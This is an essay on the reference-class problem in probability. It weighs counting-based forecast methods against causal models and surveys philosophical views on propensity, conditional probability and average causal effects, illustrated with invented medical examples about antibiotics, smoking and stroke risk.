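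### Counting outcomes and assuming causes

The methods differ in what they require and in what they can deliver:

| Method | Needs | Delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Outcomes in each proposed class | The class with the better score |
| Multicalibration | A list of groups and outcomes in each | Forecasts that are right on average in every listed group |
| Reconciliation | New outcomes for people on whom two models disagree | More accurate models that agree closely about most people |
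| Adjustment with a causal graph | A correct graph and enough variables to block every back-door path | The average result of choosing a treatment |
| Transport | A correct account of how two populations differ | Results for a population that had no trial |

The first three rows have a practical advantage because people who reject each other's causal theories can still count outcomes together and use the counts to identify a bad forecast, whatever theory produced it. A mistaken causal graph can go unnoticed because several graphs may fit the same data.

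But the first three methods need recorded outcomes to count. Knowing how the drug works corrected the forecast for penicillin patients with resistant strains, but none of these methods could have done so if no hospital had recorded both treatment and strain.

Recorded outcomes can also reflect a different risk from the one a doctor needs to estimate. Suppose a model trained on hospital records gives pneumonia patients with asthma a 5% risk of death, while a doctor considering sending them home estimates 20%. The patients in the records all received intensive care, so reconciliation would lower the doctor's estimate to 5%, which is the wrong figure for deciding who can go home.

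## What a causal model takes for granted

The doctor who estimates that a pneumonia patient with asthma has a 20% risk of dying at home relies on a causal model. But somebody had to choose the model's variables, decide how finely to divide them, and estimate its probabilities from some group of patients. A critic can therefore object that causal models only shift the reference-class problem from choosing a class for Jones to choosing a model.

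### Two problems with one name

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference-class problem is two problems. The metaphysical problem is whether a case has a single true probability. John Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one when classed as a fifty-year-old man and another when classed as a person with tuberculosis, and it is unclear which, if either, is his real chance. The epistemological problem is which probability should guide someone who has to act, such as an insurer pricing Smith's policy.

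Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem disappears once we treat all probability as conditional. Textbooks usually start with P(G) and define P(G|F) as a ratio, but Hájek starts with P(G|F), so every probability needs both an outcome and a condition. Asking for Jane Jones's probability of recovery without giving a condition is then like asking how fast a passenger walking through a moving train is going. She may be going 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither is her "real" speed. Among the 2,000 patients used to illustrate Vityaev's rules, the probability of recovery is 86% given penicillin, and 5% given penicillin and a resistant strain. Both statements are true of Jones's case, and there is no further fact about which probability is hers.

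Hempel had already said that "almost certain" describes a conclusion only in relation to particular premises, and Hájek's proposal has the same limitation. Jane Jones's doctor has two true conditional probabilities and still needs to know which one to act on. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

He also argues that the reference-class problem isn't limited to people who define probability as frequency. Some philosophers define it as a degree of belief, and a very permissive version of that theory avoids the problem by allowing any beliefs that obey the laws of probability. But as the philosopher Arjun Devanesan (2023) notes in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, someone could then be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they were 1% sure that it won't. Beliefs like that are no use to a doctor. Once a theory requires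 beliefs to fit the evidence, its supporters have to say which evidence, and the problem returns.

### Letting causes pick the class

Some philosophers reply that causation picks out the right condition. They understand probability as propensity, the tendency of a setup to produce an outcome. James Fetzer holds that the probability in a single case depends on all the relevant conditions, and his rule for explanations admits only properties that affect this tendency. David Miller holds that the probability depends on the whole state of the world at the time. On either view, Jones has one true probability, even if no one has worked it out.

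Hájek replies that nobody could work out the probability. A doctor can't list every condition that affects an infection, let alone describe the state of the world. Miller's version is especially hard to use because no earlier patient was in exactly the same world, so there are no matching cases to count.

In the same year, the economist Max Albert offered a more practical version, which restated the propensity theory using Pearl's causal models and asked what a decision maker needs from it. He wanted partly to solve a puzzle named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Probability theory gives a probability for Tuesday's rain given Monday's weather and for Monday's weather given Tuesday's rain, but any tendency of one to produce the other runs only from Monday to Tuesday.

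Causal models handle this well. In the earlier barometer records, the pressure had been low before 3,600 of the 4,300 storms, so

P(pressure low | storm) = 0.84

That number is useful to someone who sees storm damage and wonders what the pressure was. But if a person could somehow create a storm, the pressure beforehand would have been low at its ordinary rate:

P(pressure low | do(storm)) = 0.30

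Only the probabilities with a "do" describe tendencies, and they run from causes to effects.

Hájek's objection that the numbers are unknowable is weaker against this approach. A doctor choosing a drug needs P(recovery | do(drug)), and a randomized trial can estimate it without anyone listing all the causes of recovery.

But Albert claims that someone who bases decisions on *given* propensities doesn't also need subjective probabilities. His later *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory* (2018) links propensities to the standard theory of choice under risk, in which the decision maker already knows the probabilities. Doctors often don't know them. For example, a doctor who can't tell whether patients catch resistant strains at the city hospital or arrive with them has to judge how likely each possibility is before deciding where to send the next patient. *Interventionist decision theory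 without interventions* (Schwarz 2017) argues that fixing three problems with decision theories based on causal models leads back to roughly the older theories of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, which weight each causal hypothesis by how strongly the decision maker believes it.

The doctor also has to decide what the setup is. Giving penicillin to someone picked at random from the 2,000 patients is a setup with an 86% tendency to produce recovery, while giving it to a patient with a resistant strain is one with a 5% tendency. Both numbers are valid propensities, and Jane Jones's treatment fits both descriptions. If the doctor knows her strain, 5% is clearly the better guide because it takes account of more of what the doctor knows. Calling the numbers propensities doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

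### How finely to divide the variables

Suppose doctors treat resistant infections with either penicillin, which cures 5% of them, or a newer antibiotic, which cures 85%. They choose between the two at random, and their hospital records only that a patient had "an antibiotic". At a hospital where three quarters of these patients get penicillin,

P(recovery | do(antibiotic)) = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.25

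At another hospital, where a quarter of them get penicillin, the same calculation gives 0.65. The graph antibiotic → recovery is right at both hospitals and neither has confounding, but both numbers are badly wrong for a patient who is about to get penicillin.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *Causation: Objective or Subjective?* raises the worry that causation looks less like an objective feature of the world if causal relations hold only relative to a model that people choose. Spohn concludes that we have to show that causation is objective rather than presuppose it.

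The best reply is that the decision limits the choice of variables. A doctor prescribes a particular drug, so a variable that lumps two drugs together doesn't describe the doctor's options. Anyone can check for this mistake by splitting the variable and seeing whether intervening on each part gives different results.

Dividing a variable also doesn't show that the earlier result was false. At the first hospital, 25% is still the right figure for a patient who will get whichever antibiotic the doctors pick. Discovering a confounder is much worse. Grouping the kidney-stone patients by stone size, for example, shows that the pooled figures never measured the effect of surgery. So a model can be coarse without being wrong, and people who disagree about how much detail to include may both have correct models.

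But this reply gives no rule for when to stop dividing. Penicillin comes in different doses, and patients absorb the same dose differently. In practice, a doctor stops when further detail wouldn't change the treatment or when there are too few cases left to count, which is close to what Reichenbach advised.

### Causes that help some people and harm others

A causal model also depends on the population its numbers come from. Suppose smoking makes lung cancer twelve times as likely on average but lowers the risk for a few people with an unusual physical constitution. Cartwright's definition requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect under every set of background conditions, so smoking would not count as a cause of lung cancer. Since nobody can rule out that such people exist, nobody would have good reason to believe that smoking causes cancer, and John Dupré (1990) jokes in *Probabilistic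 Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells* that philosophy would have vindicated the tobacco industry.

Eells (1987), in *Probabilistic Causality: Reply to John Dupré*, defended the requirement against an earlier version of this criticism. He proposed making causal claims about particular populations. Smoking would then be a "mixed" factor for cancer in the whole population, a cause of it in most people, and a preventive in the unusual few.

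Dupré prefers to average. In his view C causes E if E is more common with C than without it in a fair sample, meaning one with the same mix of backgrounds as the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* writes the condition as

Σ P(E | C, B) P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C, B) P(B), summed over the backgrounds B

Each side has the same form as the adjustment formula for the kidney stones, with backgrounds in place of stone sizes. An analyst who uses that formula to estimate a treatment's effect is therefore estimating an average of Dupré's kind.

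Eells objected that such an average can change direction when the population changes. In his example, smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack for people who exercise and raises it for people who don't. With invented figures, and assuming that smoking doesn't affect whether people exercise:

| | People who exercise | People who don't | Town where 50% exercise | Town where 90% exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
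| Smoke | 4% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Don't smoke | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6.2% |

By Dupré's definition, smoking causes heart attacks in the first town and prevents them in the second. The classification changes at the point where 75% of people exercise. Eells considers smoking a mixed factor in both towns, and he called an average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept".

Dupré accepts the result. If human biochemistry had been different, smoking might have protected the heart, and he sees no reason why people's exercise habits couldn't make the same kind of difference. He adds that Eells's populations are impossible to identify in practice. Thirty-one yes-or-no factors produce about 2.1 billion combinations, which Dupré compares with the size of the human population, so each combination would contain very few people and many would contain none. Worse, a randomized trial measures only an average,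 so on Eells's view our best evidence about causes would tell us almost nothing about them. Dupré suggests that if averages are a sorry excuse, the fault may lie with the world rather than with us.

He also points out that, oddly, if we count only the backgrounds that actually occur, the birth of one baby with a unique constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as mostly about how to use the word "cause", because Dupré and Eells seem to agree about which factors matter. Naftali Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, argues that causal graphs make the dispute unnecessary. An arrow from smoking to heart attacks means only that smoking makes some difference to heart attacks under some background conditions. It doesn't show whether smoking raises or lowers the risk, or whether the effect is the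 same for everyone. The analyst learns those details from the data after dealing with confounding.

In Weinberger's example, exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points for the quarter of people with a family history of it, and by 10 points for everyone else. The average effect is

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 points

A researcher can measure this average without knowing anyone's family history, as long as the sample is random in that respect and nothing confounds the comparison. If the average is different elsewhere, Weinberger says, the description changes because the effect itself changes, so this isn't a reference-class problem.

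That seems right as an answer to Hájek's metaphysical problem. Smoking raises the risk in one town and lowers it in the other, and the two statements don't conflict. But a smoker in the first town who exercises may wonder whether to quit. The town's average suggests that quitting would lower her risk of a heart attack by two points, while the figures for people who exercise suggest it would raise her risk by two points. Both effects are real and free of confounding. She should obviously use the figures for people who exercise, but she can do so only because somebody recorded exercise. Her diet or genes might reverse the answer again, and she can't tell from the arrow whether they do.

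### If every outcome has a complete cause

Among the 2,000 patients, 95% of those who took penicillin for an ordinary strain recovered. Perhaps the other 5% had weak immune systems or missed some doses. If the world is deterministic, adding such causes to the model would eventually leave only classes with recovery rates of 0 or 100%. A determinist would say the same of Salmon's homogeneous classes. The 95% would then seem to reflect how early the modeler stopped adding causes.

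In a deterministic world, Fetzer's full set of relevant conditions would make Jones's true probability 0 or 1, which is awkward for anyone who wants the complete list of causes to define that probability. Dupré accuses Eells of "covert determinism" for a related reason. Eells assumes that a complete set of factors exists and that, once they are all fixed, a cause always changes the probability of its effect in the same direction. Dupré doubts that any such finest level of description exists.

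Weinberger answers that the probabilities in a causal model can reflect how the factors left out of the model vary across a population, so they don't have to be irreducible chances. On this view, the 95% is a fact about people with ordinary strains, including how many of them have weak immune systems, and would still hold if every recovery had a complete cause.

A much older idea supports this. In *The Chances of Propensities*, Mauricio Suárez (2018) describes a tradition going back to Henri Poincaré, in which objective chances come from deterministic processes that start from randomly varying conditions. On a roulette wheel, for example, a tiny increase in the speed of the spin can move the ball from red to black, so almost any smooth spread of speeds makes red and black about equally common. These chances are objective even if physics determines the result of every spin.

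A roulette wheel lands on red about as often whether the croupier is strong or weak, but the share of patients who recover can change a great deal with the share who have weak immune systems. Determinism therefore leaves medical probabilities meaningful but makes them depend on the population they came from. A doctor who quotes the 95% to a patient from another population is assuming that the unlisted causes are about as common there.

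### A 10% risk of stroke

Devanesan asks what a doctor could mean by saying that a patient has a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years. The figure might come from 1,000 similar patients, 100 of whom had strokes. Each patient may have had a 10% tendency to have one. Or 200 of them may have had a 50% tendency and the other 800 none. Or the outcomes may have been physically determined in advance, with 100 patients certain to have a stroke and 900 certain not to. The records would look the same in each case.

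The philosopher Jonathan Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, thinks doctors usually use "risk" to mean a propensity, a property of the patient's body. That would explain why they say a statin, a drug that reduces cholesterol, "lowers" a patient's risk. They don't mean that the pill lowers their own confidence that the patient will fall ill.

Fuller has several objections to this reading. Strokes and heart attacks come from blood clots and fatty deposits, and it isn't obvious that these processes involve any real chance. If they do, the chances probably differ a lot between patients, since the measured risk of a heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1% to over 50% across common groups of patients. The studies also count outcomes in a group rather than examining what gives each patient a tendency toward them. We can learn that a hundred-sided die has a 3% tendency to land on gray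 by looking at the die and finding three gray faces. A medical study is more like counting the gray balls in an urn. If 3% are gray, the chance of drawing a gray ball is 3%, but that doesn't mean each ball is 3% gray.

He also worries about the practical effects. Telling everyone that they carry a personal risk can turn healthy people into patients, and telling everyone that a statin lowers their risk suggests that the drug helps them all. If only 200 of the 1,000 patients can have a stroke, the other 800 would be taking a drug to prevent a stroke they could not have.

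Fuller proposes that the probability given for a patient should express how confident a doctor ought to be, given the evidence. In his example, 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years without a statin, and 2% have one with it. A doctor who knows nothing else about a patient should be 3% confident that the patient will have a heart attack without the drug and 2% confident with it. The difference still reflects the drug's effect, because it comes from trials, and nobody has to assume that the patient's body contains a 3% tendency to have a heart attack.

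Devanesan replies that calling the number a degree of confidence still doesn't tell the doctor which group's rate to use if the patient is also a smoker, a diabetic or an athlete. Devanesan adds that a doctor who has no idea how a patient's two drugs interact has no rational basis for any particular number. Williamson would disagree, since his maximum-entropy method still supplies one.

Fuller partly concedes the point. He says the doctor's confidence still rests on a fact about a population rather than facts particular to the person, and that this part of the problem is unresolved.

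Devanesan argues that the doctor's real task is to build an appropriate causal or statistical model. The patient's propensity then follows from the model, and the doctor's confidence should match it. This describes the work better than Fuller's account does, but the step from model to propensity sounds too easy. A model with a few variables gives the average for people who match the patient on those variables, in a population with a particular mix of other characteristics. It gives the patient's own propensity only if nothing else about the patient affects the outcome.

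Suppose doctors offer a drug to anyone whose five-year risk of stroke is above 8%. A patient's age and blood pressure put her in a group with a 10% risk, but she also runs marathons, and runners of her age have a 4% risk. Whether she gets the drug depends on which group her doctor uses, regardless of whether the doctor interprets the risk as a tendency in her arteries or as a degree of confidence.

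The doctor could avoid the dispute over interpretation by telling her that 10% of people with her age and blood pressure who receive the usual care have a stroke within five years. That statement is true under either interpretation, and it specifies the class, so she can ask whether her running changes anything. To answer, the doctor would need either records of runners with high blood pressure or enough knowledge of how running affects strokes to do without them.
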